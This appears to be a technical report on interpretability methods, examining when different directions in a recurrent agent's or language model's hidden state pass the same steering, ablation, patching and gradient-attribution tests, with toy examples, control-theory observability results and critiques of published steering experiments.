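# When different directions in an agent's memory pass the same causal and gradient tests

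## Memory states, directions and the tests applied to them

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until it performs well, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the numbers the network produces as it runs. They often look for a direction in those numbers that stands for something a person can name, such as a planned move or a remembered signal. They test the direction by changing the numbers along it, or by computing how sensitive the output is to such a change. They treat a matching shift in behaviour as evidence for the direction, but quite different directions can pass the same tests.

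### How a recurrent agent works

An agent receives observations and chooses actions, step after step. The latest observation is often not enough to act on: a robot at a junction may need a signal that it passed ten steps earlier. A recurrent agent handles this with a hidden state (or memory state), a list of numbers of fixed length that the network carries from one step to the next. At each step the network combines the old state h(t−1) with the new observation o(t) to make a new state, and then computes a score for each available action from that state:

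h(t) = F(h(t−1), o(t)), scores(t) = G(h(t))

The agent takes the action with the highest score, or draws one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. F and G stay fixed, so the past can affect later actions only through h.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent of this kind on a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The observation is a 10-by-10 image with one pixel per tile. A stack of three recurrent layers processes it three times per move, and a small network turns the last layer's output into scores for the four possible moves. Each layer's state has 64 numbers for every square of the board, or 6,400 per layer and 19,200 in all. They rewarded the agent for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, with a small penalty per step, but not for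 planning itself. Even so, a linear function of the state predicts which way a box will move, up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy.

The entries of an agent's memory state have no labels. On the standard reading, the state tracks a belief about the parts of the world that the agent cannot observe. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes this reading before proposing another. Experiments have found that memory states contain information about these unobserved parts. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear decoders used a foraging agent's current memory state to recover its position, relative to its starting frame of reference, as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

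### Language models as a source of evidence

Much of the evidence about directions comes from language models, most of which are transformers and have a different kind of memory. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it maintains a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation vector. As with a hidden state, later computation depends on it, and an experimenter can copy it, edit it and let the run continue.

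A transformer's residual stream passes through layers with different weights, while a recurrent network's hidden state is updated over time by the same function. A transformer can also use what it computed for every earlier token through attention, so its past doesn't have to fit into one vector. When a language model works as an agent, its input is a growing record of the task, observations and actions so far, which *REVEAL* (2026) writes as H(t) = (q, o0, a0, o1, …, o(t)). Editing one activation vector leaves the rest of that record in place, but editing a recurrent state changes the only information carried from earlier steps to the next.

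Some language models also have a recurrent memory. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studied Qwen3.5 and other models with layers that store this memory as a matrix, which each token updates and later tokens read. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied a method for steering transformers to two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. Editing either the residual stream or the compressed state shifted behaviour, but editing both at once achieved less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because an edit to the activations already alters the state. Results from transformers are therefore relevant to recurrent agents, but can't be assumed to hold for them.

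### Directions and features

A state h with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is given by a vector v, whose length is set to 1 because only its orientation matters. The dot product v·h, which multiplies matching entries of v and h and adds the results, measures how far h extends along v. When v points along one axis, v·h is a single entry of h.

A feature is a property that the network is said to represent and use, but researchers define the term differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding definition: any subspace counts as a feature, and what it means is a separate empirical question. In practice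 the structure is very often a single direction, and people easily shift from saying "a direction that predicts and affects X" to saying "the X feature".

Researchers came to look for features in directions partly because many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction v such that v·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the state h, and adding v to h promotes the matching behaviour. A strong version holds that the whole state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. If so, a dot product would be enough to detect a feature and an addition would be enough to change it. There may be more features than dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear detectors and of steering as support for a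 weaker version that covers only some concepts, and they list counterexamples such as features that lie on curved surfaces. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

The direction that best detects a property can differ from the direction that best changes it. Suppose one entry of the state holds a cue plus noise, and a second entry holds the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, so it points along (1, −1) and recovers the cue exactly. But the average difference between states with the cue and states without it lies entirely in the first entry, along (1, 0). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore builds its directions from averages of states rather than from the weights of a trained classifier. In this report, a reading direction is the vector against which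 a researcher measures the state, and a writing direction is the vector the researcher adds to it.

### Editing the state: steering, ablation and patching

A property can be read accurately from the state even if the network does not use it. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are linear models that predict a label from the state, to the Sokoban agent. One probe predicted which direction boxes would move, and another predicted which direction the agent would move. Both predicted fairly well, with F1 scores (which balance misses against false alarms) of 86 for the box probe and 72 for the agent probe. When the researchers edited the state to change each probe's prediction, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases for the box probe and 7% for the agent probe.

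Steering is the simplest such edit. It adds a fixed multiple of a direction while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength and sign of the edit. A common choice of v is the difference between the average state in examples with some behaviour and the average state in examples without it. The edit can also combine several directions. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, examined a recurrent network that has a state of 192 numbers and predicts how two objects will move. They added a single correction, built from four directions, and then let the network run on its own.

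Ablation removes the state's component along a direction of length 1:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

After this edit, v·h′ is zero. Since zero may be an unusual value for the network, a variant sets the component to its average value m instead, with h′ = h − (v·h − m)v. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the smallest change to h that raises a probe's reading p·h to a chosen level c. That change is (c − p·h)p/‖p‖², where ‖p‖ is the length of p. Ablation is the special case where c = 0 and p has length 1.

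Researchers also ablate whole components. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same Sokoban agent and inspected each of the 96 channels of its hidden state. Each channel holds one number per square of the board. They labelled 59 of them path channels, because a high value at a square is associated with a future move in a particular direction from that square. To test the labels, they set the previous value of a group of channels to zero and recomputed those channels from the previous observation only, which removes the long-term information the channels carried. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested a random 37 of the path channels, and the share dropped by 41.3%.

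Patching takes its replacement values from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard form, in which the experimenter overwrites some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a language model to answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A third run processes the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the copied activation was enough to bring that about in the new context. For a single direction, the patch copies only the component along v from the source state s:

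h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v

Steering, ablation and patching each add a multiple of v to the state. In steering, the experimenter chooses the multiple. In ablation, the current state determines it, and in patching, it depends on both the current state and the source state.

### Gradients and attribution

An experimenter can also estimate the effect of an edit without making it. Let f(h) be the output of interest, for example the score for turning left minus the score for turning right. The gradient g = ∇f(h) lists the slope of f with respect to each entry of the state, and for a small step ε along v,

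f(h + εv) ≈ f(h) + ε(g·v)

With several outputs, the slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per output.

Attribution multiplies an activation by its gradient to estimate how much that activation contributes to the output. The score is hᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ for entry i of the state and (v·h)(g·v) for a direction v. Ablating the direction, which removes the component v·h, should lower f by about that amount. The effect of patching can be estimated the same way. If a patch changes an activation a by δ, the true effect on an output measure M is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes this estimate as the change in activation times the slope of the metric.

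Attribution patching takes less compute than ordinary patching, which needs a new run for every component, and a large model may have billions of components. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward runs and one backward pass give an estimate for all components on a pair of prompts. The error is the gap between the true effect and this straight-line estimate, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets out to diagnose and correct it.

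### Proposing directions: PCA and sparse autoencoders

These tests need a direction to start from, and principal component analysis (PCA) can supply one. It subtracts the average state h̄ from each state h recorded while the network runs, then finds the direction v of length 1 along which the states vary most, meaning the v that maximizes the average of (v·(h − h̄))². Each later direction has the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The result is an ordered list of perpendicular directions, at most as many as the state has entries, each with its share of the variance. PCA does not use the network's outputs. Barez and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

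A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or learned dictionary, starts from the same kind of collection but allows many more directions than the state has entries, on condition that only a few are in use at a time. An encoder turns each state h into a list z of activations, mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the state as ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … (usually plus a constant). Each pair of an activation zᵢ and a direction dᵢ is called a latent. In the standard version, training minimises

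‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

averaged over the recorded states. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance. The directions dᵢ usually have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Other versions simply keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. The result is a dictionary of directions plus, for every state, a short list of the ones active in it.

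Researchers adapt the method to the memory they study. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a dictionary on the internal states of a game-playing agent, with an extra loss term that favours latents from which a linear map can recover the agent's action scores. The agent's outputs therefore influence which directions the dictionary learns, unlike in plain PCA or a standard SAE. Young's dictionary for recurrent language models consists of matrices of the same form as the model's own memory updates, so that one entry can replace one update.

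### A toy agent

An agent with three numbers in its state is small enough to check every test by hand. Call the state (h1, h2, h3). The output is

y = h1 + h2

and a positive y means that the agent turns left. Between one step and the next the state changes by a fixed rule: h1 becomes h1 + h3, h2 stays as it is, and h3 becomes 0. No new observation comes in, so the starting state and this rule determine everything that follows. A direction is now a triple of numbers, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first entry alone.

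In a real network, nobody has the update rule in such a readable form, so a researcher has to judge a direction by its test results. More than one direction may pass the same tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering language models along geometrically distinct directions produces similar refusal rates. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure behind it. Joshi and colleagues give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question whose target often stays implicit. The word "the" implies that there is one such feature to find.

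## What it means for two directions to be indistinguishable

Whether two directions are indistinguishable depends on the set of tests. Directions v and v′ are indistinguishable under a set of tests if every test in the set gives the same result for both. Each test specifies an edit (say, adding α times the direction, for some range of α), the inputs to try it on, the outputs to measure, and a horizon, which is the number of later steps that count. Adding tests can separate directions that matched before, but any two directions that already differ on one test remain distinguishable.

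Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use a definition of this kind. They pick one layer of a language model, write F for everything after it, and treat v and v′ as equivalent if

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′)

for every prompt x and every strength α. The output is the full list of logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. This is a demanding standard, since one prompt and one strength with different logits are enough to break the equivalence. Real experiments try a few strengths on a hundred or so prompts, and often replace the logits with a single score, such as how formal the text is. Directions that match in such an experiment are indistinguishable relative to that much smaller set.

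### First-order effects and the null space

For a small edit, the Jacobian J at the current state gives the answer. Adding αv changes the outputs by about αJv, so v and v′ have the same first-order effect exactly when Jv = Jv′. Because J is linear, this is the same condition as

J(v′ − v) = 0

The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. Two directions have equal first-order effects exactly when their difference lies in this null space. If a direction v works, adding any null-space vector to it gives another direction that works equally well to first order.

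If the state has d entries and J has rank r, meaning r linearly independent rows, the null space has d − r dimensions. The rank can't exceed the number of outputs. The Sokoban agent has 19,200 entries in its state and four action scores. So at any single state, at least 19,196 independent directions have no first-order effect on the scores for the current move, whatever the agent has learned.

Testing on more states rules out more alternatives to v, because J usually differs from state to state in a nonlinear network and v′ − v has to lie in the null space at every state tested. For the Sokoban agent, each new state adds at most four independent rows, so eliminating the null space would take at least 4,800 states, and more if the rows repeat one another. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the rows do repeat in language models, because all prompts probe the same limited set of output changes,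 and that more behavioural data therefore can't resolve the ambiguity. They did not compute the Jacobians that would confirm this.

A language model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand entries in each activation vector, so J could have full rank and no null space. Each layer also adds its output to the vector it received, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a change, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes it. A direction passes through the layer unless the layer's own contribution cancels it.

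Many directions may still have very weak effects. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, and a zero singular value marks a null direction. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four language models, on 96 prompts, and fits power laws to the singular values. Under a power law the values fall off gradually, so the number of "active" directions depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the stable rank of the linear map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.04 but no null directions, so a low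 stable rank is evidence that a few directions dominate, but not that the others have no effect.

### Effects on later steps

An edit to a memory state may leave the current action alone and change a later one. Control theory has an exact treatment of this for linear systems. Suppose the state follows h(t+1) = Ah(t) and the output is y(t) = Ch(t), where A and C are fixed matrices. (Known inputs add a known amount to the outputs, which a researcher can subtract.) Adding v to the state now changes the successive outputs by

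Cv, CAv, CA²v, …

Two directions v and v′ have the same effect over T steps exactly when C, CA, …, CA^(T−1) all send v′ − v to zero. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, stack these matrices into one and show that its null space is the set of states unobservable over T steps. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, uses the same condition to define when two states are indistinguishable in n steps.

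This null space can only shrink as T grows, and for a state with n entries it stops shrinking within n steps, because Aⁿ is a linear combination of the lower powers of A. The remaining directions never affect any later output and form the unobservable subspace. The update maps this subspace into itself, so an edit inside it may persist in memory indefinitely without affecting any action.

Dahleh and colleagues illustrate the role of timing with an oscillating particle whose state is its position and velocity. The observer sees only the position. One reading gives no information about the velocity, but a second normally determines it. If the time between readings is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, however, the velocity has no effect on any reading.

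Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable (inputs can drive it) and observable (outputs reveal it). An interpretability researcher can edit the state directly, and so can change it along directions that no sequence of observations would. But a researcher who looks only at outputs still cannot detect the unobservable directions.

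For a trained agent, the result holds only to first order, with the Jacobian of the update at each step replacing A. An agent that acts differently will also get different observations afterwards, so the researcher has to replay a fixed sequence of observations or treat the environment as part of the system.

### The toy agent

The toy agent introduced earlier has output y = h1 + h2, and at each step h3 moves into h1 and then becomes zero. So C = (1, 1, 0), CA = (1, 1, 1), and every later matrix in the series is (1, 1, 1) again. Starting from the state (2, 1, 0), some simple edits have these effects:

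| Edit | Output now | Output at every later step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Add 1 to h1 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 1 to h2 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 1 to h3 | 3 | 4 |
| Add (1, −1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set h2 to 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the researcher looks only at the current output, the null space has two dimensions, spanned by (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and h3 seems irrelevant. If the researcher also looks at the next output, only multiples of (1, −1, 0) remain in the null space, and these make up the unobservable subspace. A researcher who measured only the next output could not tell h1, h2 and h3 apart, because adding a unit to any of them has the same effect on that output.

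Steering cannot distinguish h1 from h2 at any strength or horizon, and the gradient of the output with respect to each is 1. Ablation does distinguish them at this state because it removes the entry's current value, which is 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. If both entries held 2, ablation would also fail, and the researcher would need a state in which their values differ.

### Cosine similarity depends on coordinates

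Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The toy agent's h1 and h2 directions have a cosine similarity of 0, which suggests that they are unrelated.

Now build a second agent that stores the same information differently:

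k1 = h1 + h2, k2 = 0.1 × h2, k3 = h3

The second agent outputs y = k1. At each step k1 becomes k1 + k3, k2 stays the same and k3 becomes 0. From matching starting states, both agents produce the same outputs forever. Adding 1 to h1 in the first agent corresponds to adding (1, 0, 0) in the second, and adding 1 to h2 corresponds to adding (1, 0.1, 0). These two edits have the same effects as in the first agent, where they are perpendicular, but here they are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.995.

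Kalman treats the state vector as abstract because its coordinates are an arbitrary choice, whereas inputs and outputs are physical quantities. If an input-output relation doesn't change over time, the smallest linear systems that reproduce it are all the same up to a fixed change of coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the neural-network version, which uses an invertible matrix A to replace the state h with Ah, the next layer's weights W with WA⁻¹, and the steering vector v with Av. They note that steering alone can't do this, since it requires changing the weights. The cosine between two directions is well defined within one trained network, but it doesn't measure how similar their functions are, because another network with the same behaviour could have different cosines. Many recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to each entry of the state separately, which restricts the changes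 of coordinates that leave the computation intact.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares separately trained copies of the same transformer, including nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m that started from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting their average would. With a single rotation fitted on one batch of activations, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. The rotation was about as far from the identity as a random one would be. Yet even before the rotation, 98% of the dictionary directions in one copy had a partner in the other with a cosine above 0.5. These findings are hard to reconcile, since a random rotation of the whole space ought to turn the dictionary directions too. McCann's explanation is that the encoder, which reads the activations, works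 in a rotated frame while the decoder directions line up. In any case, the failure to transfer is a good reason not to judge two dictionaries by the cosines of their decoder directions alone.

Some properties of a memory, such as the eigenvalues of its update matrix, don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one step scales a pattern without otherwise changing it. The toy agent has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0 in both versions, so two patterns persist and one disappears after a step. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, prove that, under stated assumptions, a set of eigenvalues describing how a transformer's activations change from layer to layer can be estimated reliably from data. The corresponding directions were less useful for explanation. They predicted ablation effects on a standard language task better than random directions did, but worse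 than principal components.

### Reading and writing directions

The vector (1, 0, 0) adds to h1 in both versions of the toy agent, but ablating it gives different outputs. Removing the (1, 0, 0) component from the original agent's state (2, 1, 0) leaves an output of 1. In the second agent the same state is (3, 0.1, 0), and removing that component leaves an output of 0.

The difference arises because ablation measures the state along v and then subtracts along the same vector. In the second agent, the vector that adds to h1 is still (1, 0, 0), but the vector that measures h1 is (1, −10, 0), since k1 − 10 × k2 = h1. A change of coordinates changes writing directions and reading directions differently, so a vector that does both jobs in one version may not do both in another.

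Reading and writing directions can also differ because the best detector cancels noise, as with the noisy cue described earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Their example has two measurement channels and two experimental conditions. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. The second averages 0 in both, so on its own it carries no information about the condition. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

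There is an exact way back from the reading vector w to the pattern a that the property leaves in the data:

a = Σw / var(w·h)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists how the entries of the data vary together. In the example, the noise has variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. Multiplying the noise covariance matrix by (1, 2) gives 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 for the first channel and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for the second. The difference between the conditions adds variance only to the first channel, so the pattern still points along (1, 0), as it should. The vectors w and a are parallel only if w is an eigenvector of Σ. Every w is an eigenvector if the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

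The pattern a is a natural choice of writing direction because adding it reproduces how the recorded states change with the property. But the formula for a uses only the recorded states, not the network's outputs. If some cue in the toy agent's past raised h1 and lowered h2 by the same amount, the pattern would be (1, −1, 0), and steering along it would have no effect.

### Steering vectors in two language models

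Venkatesh and Kurapath aimed to show that the null-space ambiguity matters in practice. Using the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they studied five traits of generated text: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a professional email and for a text to a friend, and took the average difference in activations as the steering vector v. Ready-made classifiers then scored the steered text for the trait on a scale from 0 to 1.

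The main test compared v with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector at right angles to v, on 100 new prompts. The gap between the two sets of scores was measured with Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and an absolute value below 0.2 counted as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and did not exceed 0.19 for any trait. The scores also stayed close together as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3.

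A broader test used 50 random orthogonal vectors per trait. The average absolute d was below 0.2 in seven of the ten combinations of model and trait. It was higher for sentiment in both models (0.29 and 0.27) and for politeness in Llama (0.24). When Venkatesh and Kurapath moved to prompts on other topics and in other genres, the effects were mostly larger than in the first test but did not grow sharply. The largest values, about 0.7, came from truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute these values to high variance in the classifier scores. But d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone should make it smaller.

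They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the absolute value of d never exceeded 0.26. They find sentiment in Llama the most striking case, with a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19. They call these vectors nearly opposite, but the angle between them is about 123 degrees. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they could have reported a cosine of 0.54 instead. To first order, reversing the component reverses its effect, so both signs can match v only if neither has much effect. A match between partly opposed vectors therefore raises the question of how far either one moved the sentiment score. A plot shows the scores from zero strength upwards, but the reported effect sizes compare steered text only with other steered text.

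### Does the null space explain the results?

If v⊥ lay in the null space, adding it would leave the logits unchanged, at least to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured this in an appendix, with v⊥ scaled to the same length as v. The table gives the distance between the logits with and without each addition:

| Trait | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: then adding v⊥ | Llama: adding v | Llama: then adding v⊥ |
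| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

The orthogonal vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. So v and v + v⊥ are distinguishable by their logits.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data as support for equivalence, because replacing v with an unrelated random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding v⊥ did. The ratio of the smaller distance to the larger was between 0.47 and 0.73. Geometry alone would produce a ratio of this size. Going from v to v + v⊥ is a step of length ‖v‖, while going from v to a random vector of the same length is a step of about √2 × ‖v‖, since random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. If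 the logits responded equally to steps in all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's values are close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73, but Llama's range from 0.47 to 0.68, low enough to need further explanation.

The estimate of the null space has a different problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath report effective ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 for Qwen, out of 2,048. They conclude that 86% to 94% of the activation space is inert. But these ranks come from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. A covariance matrix from 200 samples can't have a rank above 200, whatever the model is like. It also measures where activations vary, which is a separate matter from what the outputs respond to. If h2 never varied in the toy agent's recorded states, the covariance would make it look inert, yet adding to h2 would still raise the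 output. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the two spaces coincide. (The percentages don't follow from their own formula either. A rank of 57 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6%, not 94.3%, which is what 57 out of 1,000 would leave.)

The lengths of the vectors matter too. In the main test v⊥ has length 1, but the description of v doesn't mention any rescaling. If v were 10 units long, the cosine between v and v + v⊥ would be 0.995, and we would expect them to behave similarly. With equal lengths, as in the logit test, the cosine is 0.71.

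A small average d is also weaker evidence than a test of equivalence, which requires the confidence interval to lie within a margin chosen in advance. With 100 independent scores on each side, the 95% interval for d extends about 0.28 on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit between −0.2 and 0.2. If there were no true difference, chance alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11, and several of the reported values are close to that. The data for most traits are therefore compatible with no difference, but for a single direction they can't rule out a difference larger than the margin.

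A simpler account fits both the trait scores and the logits without requiring most of the activation space to be inert. A trait score is one number, so to first order it responds to only one direction, its gradient. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction, so it will hardly move the trait score, but it can still move thousands of logits in ways unrelated to the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath give much the same explanation in an appendix, comparing v to a steady wind and the remaining effect of v⊥ to turbulence.

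Their central warning still holds in a narrower form. The algebra is correct wherever a null space exists, and an agent with a large state and a few action scores always has one at each state. A steering result based on one behavioural score also leaves the direction almost entirely undetermined. The experiments don't show that language models have a large null space with respect to their full output.

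### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

A 2024 experiment used optimisation to look for alternative steering vectors, rather than drawing them at random as Venkatesh and Kurapath did. It started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model, answer in Python code when added at layer 8. It then used gradient descent to search for new vectors that produced the same average activations at layer 16 on one prompt. Each new vector had to be perpendicular to the original and to all those found before it. Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors shrank to nothing. More than 800 of these made the model write code, mostly in Python, and they also worked on other prompts.

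The new vectors had lengths of around 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working and the model refused the request as it normally would.

One proposed explanation is that the model represents common features redundantly, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else. The experimenter doubted that this would take 800 copies. Another is that these are adversarial vectors, unlike anything the model produces on its own. The vectors' unusual lengths fit this idea, but their success on other prompts counts against it. A third is that each vector promotes a different token associated with code, and the model then continues from that token.

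Commenters on the experiment also suggested that there is one effective direction u and that every successful vector has a small component along it. The squared cosines between u and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors have equal cosines with u, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At that maximum, a vector of length 20 would have a component of about 0.7 along u. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match this, while a new vector shortened to length 7 would have a component of only about 0.25, which may be too small to work.

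The average of the first 20 new vectors made the model refuse, even though this account predicts that it should work, because averaging keeps the shared push of 0.7 while the rest partly cancels. When the experimenter scaled such averages up to the length of a single vector, the model wrote code again. The length of the edit therefore seems to matter as well as its component along u, which a purely linear account can't explain.

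At length 7, only the original direction produces code, so it is easy to tell apart from the new ones at equal length. This comparison doesn't test whether the full-length vectors are equivalent in Venkatesh and Kurapath's sense, because that test would require scaling both by the same factor. To be equivalent, a new vector shortened from 20 to 7 would have to match the original shortened from 7 to about 2.5.

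## What gradients can and cannot separate

Searching for code-writing vectors required running the model on every candidate. A gradient takes far less compute, because one backward pass gives the first-order effect of every direction in the state, including directions nobody has thought to try. But attributions can be degenerate, meaning that many directions get the same score and the score gives no reason to prefer one of them.

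### One output has one gradient

For a single output f, the gradient g is one vector. The slope of f along a direction v of length 1 is

g·v = ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and g. Nothing else about v matters. In a three-dimensional state, the directions at a given angle to g form a circle, and in n dimensions they form a sphere of n − 2 dimensions.

The gradient of the toy agent's next output is (1, 1, 1), so the slope along each of the three axes is 1. The slope along the unit direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) is also 1. The slope is steepest along the gradient's direction, (1, 1, 1)/√3, where it is about 1.73. A researcher who ranked directions by slope would therefore rank an equal mixture of the three entries above any single entry.

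Attribution multiplies the slope by v·h, which separates some directions that have equal slopes. In the state (2, 1, 0), the three axes get attributions of 2, 1 and 0. But these differences come entirely from the state, and in the state (1, 1, 1) the axes get equal attributions. Even in the state (2, 1, 0), the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) gets an attribution of 2, the same as h1.

### Every complete basis gives the same total

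Suppose a researcher writes the state as a sum of components, h = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + …, and adds up their attributions:

c₁(g·b₁) + c₂(g·b₂) + … = g·(c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + …) = g·h

The total attribution is the same for any directions b₁, b₂ and so on whose components add up to h, whether the components come from PCA, a dictionary or the raw entries of the state.

In practice the totals can differ for two reasons. First, PCA measures the state from its average h̄, so its total is g·(h − h̄), while a dictionary usually has its own constant term. Second, a dictionary leaves a reconstruction error e, which removes g·e from the total, and PCA does the same if the researcher keeps only the first few components. So a shortfall in the total shows how much a method has lost along the gradient, but not whether the directions it kept are the right ones.

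The individual attributions can match too. These three directions are perpendicular and have length 1:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

In the state (2, 1, 0), the new axes get attributions of 2, 1 and 0 for the next output, the same as the original axes. In the state (3, 1, 0), the original axes get 3, 1 and 0, while the new ones get 8/3, 5/3 and −1/3, though both sets add up to 4.

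Comparing bases by how few components hold most of the total is meaningful only when the same directions are used for many states. For a single state, pointing one axis along h gives that axis the whole total and leaves every other component at zero, but each new state would then need its own "feature". Even across many states, a sparse autoencoder has an advantage, because its training makes most activations zero, and a latent with zero activation has zero attribution.

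### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can be close to zero for a component whose removal has a large effect. Suppose the toy agent turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−y)), where y is its current output, and the state is (10, 0, 0). The probability of turning left is 0.99995. Setting h1 to zero lowers it to 0.5, but the slope at the current state is only 0.000045, so attribution predicts a drop of 0.00045, which is about 1,100 times too small.

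Measuring y instead of the probability would solve the problem here. But saturation can also happen inside a network, where changing the output measure doesn't help. Attention in a transformer uses a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If one weight is almost 1, small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, so very little gradient passes back through the scores.

Averaging gradients over states can hide an effect even if every gradient is accurate. Suppose an agent stores in h1 which side of a corridor held a reward, and it may re-enter the corridor from either end. A positive h1 makes it turn left if it enters from one end and right if it enters from the other. The slope of the left-turn score along h1 is then 1 in half the states and −1 in the others, so the average is zero even though h1 determines every turn.

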